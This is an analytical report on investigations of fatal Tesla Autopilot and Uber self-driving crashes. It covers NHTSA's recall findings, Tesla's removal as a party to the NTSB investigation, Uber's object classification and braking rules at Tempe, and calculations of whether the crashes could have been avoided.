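The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where the agency could measure this. One fatal crash closely resembled the Williston crash. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. In 2017, NHTSA had treated this kind of crash as beyond what emergency braking was designed for. This time it asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided the trailer, and concluded that one could.

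NHTSA now compared Tesla unfavorably with other carmakers, calling it an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use very freely. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, whereas the other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA was also more cautious about crash rates. It noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which airbags or similar devices had fired, and that airbags inflate in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police. It therefore relied on the circumstances of individual crashes as well as on counts.

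On 12 December 2023, after discussing these findings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. It accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and supplied a software update to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer when the system was on. NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, having found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

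On the same day, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) states that the agency had learned of 20 crashes involving updated cars, and that part of the update required owners to opt in and could easily be reversed by drivers. In tests with the camera obscured, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

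By January 2026, about 99 percent of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure measures installation, while the recall query was about whether the update worked. It is unclear whether the query is still open. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) counted five open federal investigations of Tesla in late April. The query does not appear to be among them, but a news outlet's list is weak evidence that NHTSA has closed it.

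In October 2024, NHTSA began to examine whether Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance system, recognises when poor visibility has impaired it and warns the driver. The agency closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the case is now an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

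## Tesla's removal from the Mountain View investigation

The NTSB had relied on Tesla to read the Williston car's log, and it needed the same help after the Mountain View crash on 23 March 2018, which killed Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer. Less than three weeks later, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation, though Tesla insisted that it had left by choice.

### Three weeks of public statements

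The NTSB at first sent only two investigators, to examine the car's battery fire. On 27 March it wrote on Twitter that it was unclear whether the car's automated control had been active. Tesla published its first blog post the same day, according to Bloomberg's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018). The company wrote that it had not yet been able to retrieve the car's log, and it blamed a damaged safety barrier for the severity of the crash. It also repeated the claim that Autopilot had cut crash rates by 40 percent. It said it did not plan to share more until the investigation was over, out of respect for the family's privacy.

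Three days later, late on a Friday night, Tesla published a second post. It had the log by then and confirmed that Autopilot had been on. Tesla wrote that Huang had received "several visual and one audible hands-on warning earlier in the drive", and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. It also wrote, in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), that he had had a clear view of the concrete divider for about five seconds and 150 metres, and that the logs showed no action.

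On 1 April an NTSB spokesman, Chris O'Neil, said the agency was "unhappy with the release of investigative information by Tesla". Mountain View Voice's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was engaged during fatal crash* (2018) adds that Tesla had apparently not warned the NTSB about the post. O'Neil did not complain about access to data, and said Tesla had been "extremely cooperative" with data access in earlier cases. Elon Musk replied on Twitter the next day that NHTSA regulates cars, that the NTSB is only an advisory body, and that Tesla releases crash data affecting public safety "immediately & always will". Musk was right about the two agencies' powers, but those powers had no bearing on whether Tesla should keep the agreement it had signed with the NTSB.

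Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called Musk on Friday 6 April. He described the call in a later letter to Musk (NTSB, 2018). Sumwalt explained the party system, pointed out that Tesla's representative had signed the party agreement, and raised an earlier release of crash data, evidently the post of 30 March. He warned that the NTSB typically revokes party status when a party breaks the rules. Musk said that Tesla wanted to remain a party. An NTSB spokesman told reporters on 9 April that Sumwalt had found the conversation "very constructive".

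On 10 April Tesla issued a statement that blamed Huang and denied any moral or legal liability. Tesla said that, according to his family, Huang had known Autopilot was unreliable at that spot and had used it there anyway. It also said the crash could only have happened if he had not been watching the road, although the car had given him "multiple warnings to do so". Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reports that Tesla issued the statement after the family hired a law firm.

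The NTSB learned of the statement on 11 April. That evening, Sumwalt and the agency's managing director called Musk and told him that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation. Late that night, Tesla announced that it had withdrawn from the agreement (Fortune, 2018).

The NTSB announced Tesla's removal on 12 April and published Sumwalt's letter. Sumwalt wrote that Tesla had released investigative information before the NTSB had vetted and confirmed it. He also described Tesla's 10 April statement as incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause. Tesla accused the NTSB of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety", and said it would complain to Congress and request records under the Freedom of Information Act. Musk told CBS the next morning that a year was "way too long" to wait before releasing information.

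### Removed or withdrawn?

Although their statements differ, Tesla and the NTSB agree that when Tesla spoke, it knew the rule on making statements and the penalty for breaking it. FenderBender's *Tesla Booted From Autopilot Crash Investigation* carries a fuller version of Tesla's statement, in which the company said the NTSB had told it the previous week that it would lose its party status if it made any further statements. Tesla said it had therefore chosen to withdraw on Tuesday 10 April and had issued its statement to correct misleading claims about Autopilot.

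Tesla and the NTSB disagree about who acted first, and the NTSB's version has better support. Tesla announced its withdrawal only on Wednesday night, after Sumwalt's call. If it did withdraw on Tuesday, it seems not to have told the NTSB. In his letter, Sumwalt treats Tesla as a party until the call and says that it issued its statement without notice or consultation. Korosec reports that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt its removal.

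The order of events matters mainly to companies that sign these agreements in future. Any party can leave an investigation and then speak freely. But if Tesla was still a party on 10 April, it spoke while bound by the agreement and while it had access to the investigation.

### The publication rule

Each party representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, a form that comes with guidance. Until the Board adopts its final report, only NTSB staff may publicly disclose investigative findings, and they may release only verified facts. Parties also may not offer outsiders opinions or analysis of the accident. Tesla's second blog post mostly broke the rule on disclosure. Its statement of 10 April clearly broke the rule against opinion and analysis, since it claimed that the crash could have happened in only one way.

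The Code of Federal Regulations forbids parties to release information "obtained during an investigation" before the NTSB does. Tesla recovered the log after the investigation had begun, and the rule doesn't distinguish between data that a company extracts from its own product and data that it receives from the NTSB.

A party also may not use its participation to prepare for litigation, or claim in a lawsuit over the accident that records it received through the investigation are privileged. In exchange, its engineers join the working groups, sign the field notes and comment on the draft factual reports.

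Under the agreement, a company that needs to tell users of its product about a safety problem can send a written draft to the investigator-in-charge and ask for permission to release it. The NTSB also publishes facts well before the final report, and parties may repeat what it has published. Tesla's complaint that the agreement "prevents public release of information for over a year" is therefore too broad, although a party cannot argue publicly about the cause for a year or more.

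### What changed after the removal

Tesla still had to supply data after its removal. The NTSB said in a release, reprinted in Auto Connected Car News' *Tesla banned from NTSB investigation of TeslaX fatal crash due to violations* (2018), that it expected Tesla, as the car's manufacturer, to cooperate with data requests. The NTSB could also have used its subpoena power. Tesla promised to keep helping, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Crash Probe Over Autopilot Data Flap* (2018).

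Tesla appears to have kept that promise. The NTSB wrote in an appendix to its final report that the office of Tesla's general counsel continued to assist and answered investigators' technical questions. Lawyers may not represent a party, so before the removal the NTSB would have asked a technical representative such questions. Answers through a legal department are likely to be slower and more guarded, although the NTSB did not complain of this in the appendix.

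The report contains a good deal that only Tesla could have told the NTSB. Tesla had tried 13 times in the nine days before the crash to send the car a software update, and each attempt had failed because of a poor connection. By late March 2019, a year after the removal, Tesla was telling the NTSB that 99.8 percent of its US fleet had the update. Tesla also answered a hypothetical question about whether painted stripes in the area beside the exit lane would have kept Autosteer out of it. (They would not have, it said, with the software then installed.)

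The dispute's timing also limited the harm to the investigation. Tesla had recovered the log by 30 March, before its removal, and this was the step for which the NTSB most needed its help. Removing Tesla in the first few days might have done much more harm, particularly because the car had burned.

After its removal, Tesla lost its place in the groups that check the factual reports. It also lost the right to submit proposed findings and a proposed probable cause, which the regulation gives only to parties. Reuters (2018) reported that the company might no longer see some of the investigators' information before the public did, but that it was now free to defend Autopilot vigorously. The NTSB could still choose to ask Tesla to check a technical point.

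Tesla's removal left two parties to the investigation, the California Department of Transportation and the California Highway Patrol. The Board eventually criticised both for failures that had left the barrier's crash cushion unrepaired. Both agencies kept the right to put their own version of the cause in the public file, but Tesla, whose software had steered the car, lost that right.

### Did early release mislead the public?

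The NTSB mainly argues that a company will publish the facts that help it, and that the public will settle on a culprit before anyone has analysed the rest. KTVU's *In rare move, NTSB removes Tesla as party* quotes Sumwalt as saying that "uncoordinated releases of incomplete information do not further transportation safety". With the final report, readers can check Tesla's posts against the log.

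The evidence supports the individual facts Tesla gave. According to the log, the car was about 466 feet (142 metres) from the barrier 4.9 seconds before impact, which is consistent with Tesla's figures of five seconds and 150 metres. The car detected no force from the driver's hands on the wheel for about the last six seconds. It had given two visual warnings during the final stretch of Autopilot driving, one of which escalated to an audible warning.

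But Tesla's selection of facts was misleading. According to NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018), the car had given those warnings more than 15 minutes before the crash, and it had detected Huang's hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds. A reader of the 10 April statement would naturally have assumed that he had ignored warnings about the danger ahead, but the car gave none. Tesla also left out what Autopilot was doing, although the log that recorded Huang's hands also recorded the steering angle. Autosteer turned the car left, towards the barrier, 5.9 seconds before impact, at almost the same moment as the six seconds without hands began.

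Tesla had written that the car did not detect the driver's hands, but the Los Angeles Times made the stronger claim that the logs showed he "didn't have his hands on the steering wheel". The sensor measures turning force, and the NTSB notes that hands can rest on the wheel without registering. An investigator would have caught the difference, and vetting is meant to prevent this kind of error.

Tesla's conclusion was partly right. The Board found that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, and it included his lack of response in the probable cause. But it listed Autopilot's steering first, and Tesla's statement had not mentioned the phone evidence. Huang's family had reported that Autopilot had trouble at that spot. Tesla cited this to show that he had taken a known risk, but it was equally evidence of a repeated fault in the software.

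### Did owners need to know?

Tesla's argument for releasing information early is stronger in principle than it was in this crash. The final report came out 23 months after the crash, and owners used Autopilot every day in the meantime. If a carmaker learns something in the first week that could save a driver's life in the second, a rule that delays the warning could lead to that driver's death.

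Tesla's statements contained little safety information that owners could use. Tesla denied legal liability, and its posts in effect advised owners to keep their hands on the wheel, which the manual already told them to do. Tesla did not give the most useful warning, that Autosteer could leave its lane where a highway divides and the markings are worn.

A party may fix its products during an investigation, provided it tells the investigator-in-charge before it makes a planned improvement. In June 2018 Tesla released software that gave earlier warnings when the car could not find a valid lane line and no hands were on the wheel. The update also added braking for some unidentified objects in the car's path. Tesla could have made both changes as a party, without speaking publicly.

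Tesla's accusation that the NTSB leaked incomplete information is hard to assess because the company gave no examples in its statement. In Bloomberg's timeline, the NTSB's only remark about the crash itself is the tweet saying that it didn't know whether automation was on. Tesla also accused the agency of singling out the "safest cars in America". The Associated Press' *Tesla, Feds clash over release of fatal crash information* (2018) reports the company's figures of one death per 320 million miles in Teslas, against one per 86 million for all US vehicles. These figures compare fairly new, expensive cars with a national fleet that includes many old ones. They also don't address the reason for the investigation, since the NTSB picks road crashes for what it can learn from them, and few other cars on sale steered themselves.

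An earlier aviation case better supports Tesla's side. In 2009 the NTSB removed the air traffic controllers' union from its investigation of a midair collision over the Hudson River, after the union publicly disputed the agency's account of what a controller could see on his radar. Within days the NTSB corrected that account. The union had broken the rule but was right, so vetting by the NTSB does not guarantee accuracy. However, the union was correcting something the NTSB had already published, whereas Tesla published its information before the NTSB did.

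The NTSB also removed both UPS and its pilots' union from an investigation in 2014, for commenting on a cargo plane crash in Birmingham, Alabama. The removal came about a year after the crash and only weeks before the Board met to decide the cause, so they lost little access to the investigation, while Tesla lost nearly two years of it.

The NTSB did not extend the penalty to other cases. Tesla remained a party to two open investigations in California, of a Model S crash near Culver City and a battery fire after a Model X crash near Lake Forest, and Sumwalt wrote in his letter that he looked forward to working with the company on both. Excluding Tesla from every case would almost certainly have made the NTSB's own work harder, so removal is a weaker threat when only the manufacturer can read its data.

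## Tempe, 2018: what Uber's system perceived and decided

Uber remained a party to the investigation of its crash, unlike Tesla in the Mountain View case. Uber gave the NTSB a far fuller record than the Williston car had kept, including what the sensors detected, how the software classified those objects and where it expected them to go.

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of Mill Avenue in Tempe. The road had street lighting, but the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. An Uber test vehicle, a converted 2017 Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. It hit her almost side-on at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator, alone in the car, was unhurt.

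The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped and its fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The software had been driving for the previous 19 minutes, using one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. (The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the docket, gives a total of ten cameras but lists eleven.) The near-range cameras and 12 short-range ultrasonic sensors were not in use. Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were off because Uber had set them to switch off whenever its software took control.

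### From playback to timeline

Before the NTSB published any data, outsiders had little evidence except a video released by the police. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* pointed out that lidar works as well in darkness as in daylight. Its possible explanations included the lidar failing to detect Herzberg and the software mistaking her for something harmless, such as a bush. In *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*, Shashua (2018) described a test by Mobileye, the driver-assistance supplier he runs. Mobileye pointed a camera at a television playing the police video, and its software detected Herzberg about one second before impact. The test used poor images and a competitor's software, so it could not explain what had gone wrong in Uber's system.

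Uber supplied a dataset covering the preparations in its garage and the 39 minutes the car then spent on public roads. On request, it also provided a playback of the sensor data and the car's motion, which the investigators used to build a timeline. The working group on vehicle automation consisted of one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo.

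The investigators compared Uber's data on the car's motion with data from Volvo's control modules, which had recorded between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and found the two consistent. But the modules held nothing about what Uber's software had detected, and the module for Volvo's driver-assistance systems had recorded no activity because those systems were off. As at Williston, the NTSB could confirm how the car had moved but had to trust the company's account of what it had perceived. That account reflected badly on Uber, which makes selective editing less likely.

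The NTSB published this timeline in its final report. "Static" means the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. The left lane is the one next to the car's.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | System or operator action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Static | Software treats her as a new object with no known velocity |
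| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | No response to her |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | No response to her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane | No response to her |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | No response to her |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response to her |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her on the right |
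| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the software |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The car slowed in the later rows because the software had planned a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the software did plan a slowdown for her. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the car had begun to carry out that plan before the operator took the wheel.

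### Why the predicted path kept resetting

Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, called its tracking history. When the software changed the object's class, it ignored that history. It then had only a single position, which cannot show movement, and usually predicted that the object would stay there.

This happened to Herzberg repeatedly. The radar estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine. Each later switch between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" had a similar effect. The class "other" was particularly unhelpful because the software gave such objects no goal and treated them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

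When the software kept Herzberg in one class long enough to build up a tracking history, it wrongly predicted that she would travel north alongside the car, because it expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. She was walking east, towards the car's lane.

The NTSB gave three reasons for the wrong predictions: the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The timeline suggests that keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough to correct the predictions. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software continuously classified her as a bicycle. By the end of that period it had about a second of history, in which she must have moved several feet sideways, yet it still predicted that she would follow the left lane.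 Its assumption about where bicycles go seems to have outweighed her observed movement. This inference is uncertain because the NTSB notes that path prediction depended on many factors that the table leaves out.

Classifying her correctly would have helped, but perhaps not immediately. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use a person's observed velocity to predict that they would cross, but only if it continually detected them and classified them as a pedestrian.

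By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software had just changed her class to "other" and predicted that she would stay still, so it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was no longer possible. The software then classified her as a bicycle in the car's lane and detected an emergency. It did so because of where she already was, and it never predicted that she would walk across the road.

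### The one-second wait

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software began action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated an alternative path, unless the operator took over first.

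If the danger remained after the one-second delay and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking could not prevent it, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

These rules made hard braking unlikely in a real emergency, which by definition already required more braking than the software allowed. After the one-second wait, a car travelling at 43 mph would be about 19 metres closer, so the permitted braking could be enough only if the hazard had eased in the meantime, for example because the pedestrian had moved out of the way. The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ also meant that the car needed 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 m/s². At Tempe, the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact,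 so the car could not have reached that maximum in time even without the wait.

Uber said it introduced action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern. Other drivers had rear-ended Uber's test vehicles 25 times in the previous 18 months while the software was driving, although the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking played a part. The Board accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with not braking when a crash was unavoidable, and found that this combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

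The wait was also meant to give the operator time to intervene, but the software did not alert her when the wait began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. An operator watching the road would not have needed the alert, but this operator had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

### From the preliminary report to the final one

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* came out on 24 May 2018, about two months after the crash. It differs from the final report in several details:

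| | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph | 5.6 seconds before impact, at 44.3 mph |
| Classifications | Unknown object, then vehicle, then bicycle | Vehicle first, then repeated changes among other, vehicle and bicycle |
| Recognition of the emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Threshold for emergency braking | 6.5 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
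| Emergency braking by Uber's software | "Not enabled" | None for one second, then only if it could prevent the crash |
| Alert to the operator | System not designed to give one | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact |

Accounts of the crash differ slightly on timing and speed, and more on the braking rules. In May 2018 the NTSB reported that, according to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled while the car was under computer control. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking system "was disabled". That was true of Volvo's system. Uber's software could brake, and routinely did so for traffic and junctions, but it had rules against braking hard in the situation it faced at Tempe.

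The preliminary report also refers only in passing to "varying expectations of future travel path" and does not mention tracking history. A reader would reasonably have concluded that the software recognised the danger but was not allowed to stop the car. According to the final report, the software recognised no danger for more than four seconds after it first detected the pedestrian, and the braking rules applied only in the last 1.2 seconds before impact.

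The NTSB released a fuller explanation on 5 November 2019, in more than 400 pages of documents. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn’t Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers*, emphasised that the software was not designed to predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. The headline is slightly misleading, because the software could recognise pedestrians wherever they were.

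### Why did the classification keep changing?

The NTSB's own wording contributes to this confusion. In its final report, the Board states that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. That would make sense if the classifier took a person's location into account, but the NTSB mentions only lidar, radar and camera data when describing the classifier. Elsewhere, the Board attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. That is probably true, but it does not explain why the software reclassified her so often.

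Distance may have contributed to the misclassifications. The lidar first detected Herzberg from about 100 metres away, just within the range its manufacturer gave, but the software was still reclassifying her when she was less than 30 metres away. Darkness could have made the cameras less useful, since she becomes visible in the recorded video only about two seconds before impact. Yet the software reclassified her twice more after that. A classifier trained mostly on people walking and riding might well misclassify a person pushing a bicycle, though this would explain "bicycle" better than "vehicle". The NTSB did not test any of these explanations. It reported no sensor faults, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash.

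The reconstruction explains well what the system did after each classification, because engineers had set rules for tracking history, goals and braking that they could describe to investigators, but it explains almost nothing about how the software arrived at the classification. Neither of the NTSB's later reports includes the classifier's confidence in each classification or describes the examples it had learned from.

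*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses the crash to argue that a record of each component's output is not enough to identify the root cause. A wrong prediction could come from a fault in the prediction software or from the wrong classification it received, and the planning software may also have been unprepared for jaywalkers. The paper proposes rerunning a crash in simulation with one component's output corrected each time, and holding that component responsible if the collision no longer happens.

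In tests on open-source driving software with known bugs, this method identified the faulty component every time. The researchers did not have Uber's software, so they could not apply the method to Tempe. Even with the software, the method might not have found a single root cause, because either a correct classification or a better prediction from the wrong classification might have prevented the crash.

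### Uber's changes and its rerun of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules the investigators had identified. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The car would now brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

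Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking also now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority.

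Uber had planned various technical changes before the crash, so some of these changes may not have been a response to it. The company also published safety reports in November 2018. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), these included an internal recommendation to improve "the overall software system design", and Uber's engineers had been working to shorten the delay between an observation and the car's response. In the NTSB's account, the software responded late mainly because its predictions were wrong, and this kind of delay contributed little.

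Uber told the NTSB that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. But Uber was by then testing at up to 25 mph, whereas the limit at Tempe had been 45 mph. False alarms are likely to be more dangerous at higher speeds, so this result does not show that Uber could have safely removed suppression on Mill Avenue.

When investigators asked how the changes would have affected the crash, Uber ran a simulation with software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. In the simulation, the software predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before that time, which prevented the collision.

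The NTSB's two accounts of this simulation differ. The *Vehicle Automation Report* says that Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The final report says that Uber simulated the circumstances of the crash, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. Replaying the original data would directly test whether the new classifier could handle what the sensors recorded that night, whereas an artificial scene might have given it cleaner data and an easier task.

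Uber ran the simulation itself, and neither account mentions anyone outside the company rerunning the old or the new software. Volvo's simulation and a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research examined Volvo's emergency braking, not Uber's software. Neither account mentions a run of the old software in Uber's simulation. A run in which the old version again kept changing its classification of Herzberg and failed to brake would give more reason to trust the new version's success.

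## Could the crash have been avoided?

Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash with newer software was an avoidability analysis, a calculation or simulation of whether a different driver, system or action would have prevented a crash or made it less severe. The analyst chooses an alternative, such as an attentive driver or another company's emergency braking, and decides when that driver or system could have detected the hazard. The analyst then works out how far away the car was at that moment, adds a reaction time, and calculates the effect of braking.

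A driver travelling at speed v who takes t seconds to react, and then brakes at a steady deceleration a, stops in a distance of vt + v²/2a. If the hazard is at a shorter distance d, the car hits it at a speed of √(v² − 2a(d − vt)), or at its original speed if the driver has not yet begun to brake. The values to use in these formulas are uncertain, especially the moment when the hazard became detectable.

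### Ten seconds at Williston

At Williston, a crest in the road west of the junction limited how far the two drivers could see. The NTSB calculated the sight distance with a standard method from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, which assumes that a truck driver's eyes are 7.6 feet above the road and that the object is 3.5 feet high. The result was 1,132 feet, which the Tesla covered in 10.4 seconds at 74 mph. Investigators also considered a slightly longer distance, for a truck still in its turn lane, and a slightly shorter one, because the Tesla's driver sat lower than the truck driver, but neither changed the result appreciably.

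The same association's guidelines allow 8.2 seconds for a truck of this kind to turn across two lanes. Approaching traffic covers 842 feet in that time at the road's design speed of 70 mph. The truck driver could therefore see further than the guidelines required. He also had room to wait in the median, which was long enough to hold his whole vehicle.

The Tesla's driver had at most 10.4 seconds to respond. A witness saw the car come over the crest before the truck began to turn, so at first there was nothing to brake for. But he needed much less time than that. If he had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 0.8 g (both figures are assumptions, not the NTSB's), he would have stopped in about 390 feet, a distance the car covered in 3.6 seconds without braking. NHTSA had estimated that he was distracted for more than seven seconds. The Board's conclusion that either driver had time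 to prevent the crash is therefore sound, even though nobody established exactly when the trailer began to block the lane.

The Board also considered whether side guards on the trailer would have saved the driver, but thought they were unlikely to have made much difference. Side guards can stop a car from sliding underneath a trailer, but researchers typically test them at 35 mph, less than half the Tesla's speed.

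### What the operator in Tempe could have seen

In the dashboard video of the Tempe crash, Elaine Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact. Her shoes appear first, then the wheel rims of her bicycle. A driver who first saw her then and took 1.5 seconds to react would have had half a second left to brake. From the video alone, a viewer would conclude that a human driver could not have stopped in time.

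The video was misleading. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour in the days after the crash could see considerably more than the camera had recorded. The Board attributed the difference to the darkness and the camera's resolution and lens.

Four nights after the crash, Tempe police ran a test with NTSB investigators present. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, held a bicycle at several points along her probable path. Another officer drove the Uber vehicle towards the site at 5 mph and reported seeing the first officer, standing just off the median curb, from 637 feet before the point of impact. At 44 mph, a car takes almost ten seconds to cover that distance.

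The officer was driving very slowly and knew that someone was there, so the test gives the greatest distance at which a driver might have seen Herzberg. A driver who was going faster and not expecting anyone might not have noticed her from that far away. But the test does establish that the street lighting was good enough to see her. Investigators also found that nothing blocked the operator's view of Herzberg from the moment Uber's system first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet away.

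The NTSB also considered the case of an attentive driver who first noticed Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight section. The car was then 243 feet from the point of impact, and Herzberg had just entered the next lane. A driver might not have noticed her earlier, because the car was coming out of a curve and from under an overpass, and research on eye movements suggests that drivers in a curve rarely look outside their own lane. But this curve was gentle, with a radius of 3,280 feet, so an attentive driver may have noticed her sooner than the Board allowed for.

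Police had measured a braking deceleration of 0.92 g, at which the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have waited 1.9 seconds after the start of the straight, or 3.5 seconds after the system first detected Herzberg, and still stopped in time with full braking. It rounded these figures to "2 to 4 seconds" in which an attentive operator could have detected her and begun to respond.

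These figures are probably too low. The 3.5 seconds is 5.6 minus the 2.1 needed to stop, which treats the car as if it kept approaching at full speed while braking. Stopping takes about 22 metres of the 74 available from the start of the straight, which leaves about 2.6 seconds before braking had to begin, rather than 1.9.

A stronger objection is that the NTSB examined how an attentive driver would have responded, but the operator of a test vehicle has a different task. A driver knows that the car won't brake unless they do, while an operator has to watch the hazard and also decide whether the software is about to deal with it. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. A fully attentive operator might reasonably have waited a second or two to see whether the car would slow down, and that could have used up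 most of the time the Board estimated she had. The Board's wording allows for some of this doubt, since it found that she would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### The last moment to brake

The speeds in Uber's log can be used to estimate how much each of the software's braking rules mattered. The estimates below are not the NTSB's. They ignore any delay in the brakes and measure distance to where the car hit Herzberg.

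| Braking begins | Braking assumed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 m away | Steady 2.7 m/s² | Car stops just in time |
| 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m away | Steady 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) | Car stops in about 21 m |
| 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m away | Steady 7 m/s² | Car needs about 27 m and hits her at about 18 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m away | Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | Car hits her at about 24 mph |
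| 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m away | Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ | Car hits her at about 35 mph |

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the braking needed to stop was less than half the maximum Uber's software allowed. Even a person who took 1.5 seconds to react could have stopped by braking at about 4.6 m/s², roughly half the maximum possible on that road surface.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43.2 mph. The strongest braking, applied without delay, would have stopped the car about one metre short of the pedestrian. But at that speed the car travelled nearly two metres in a tenth of a second, so in practice the delay before the brakes took effect would have left it still moving when it reached her position. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have been doing about 15 mph.

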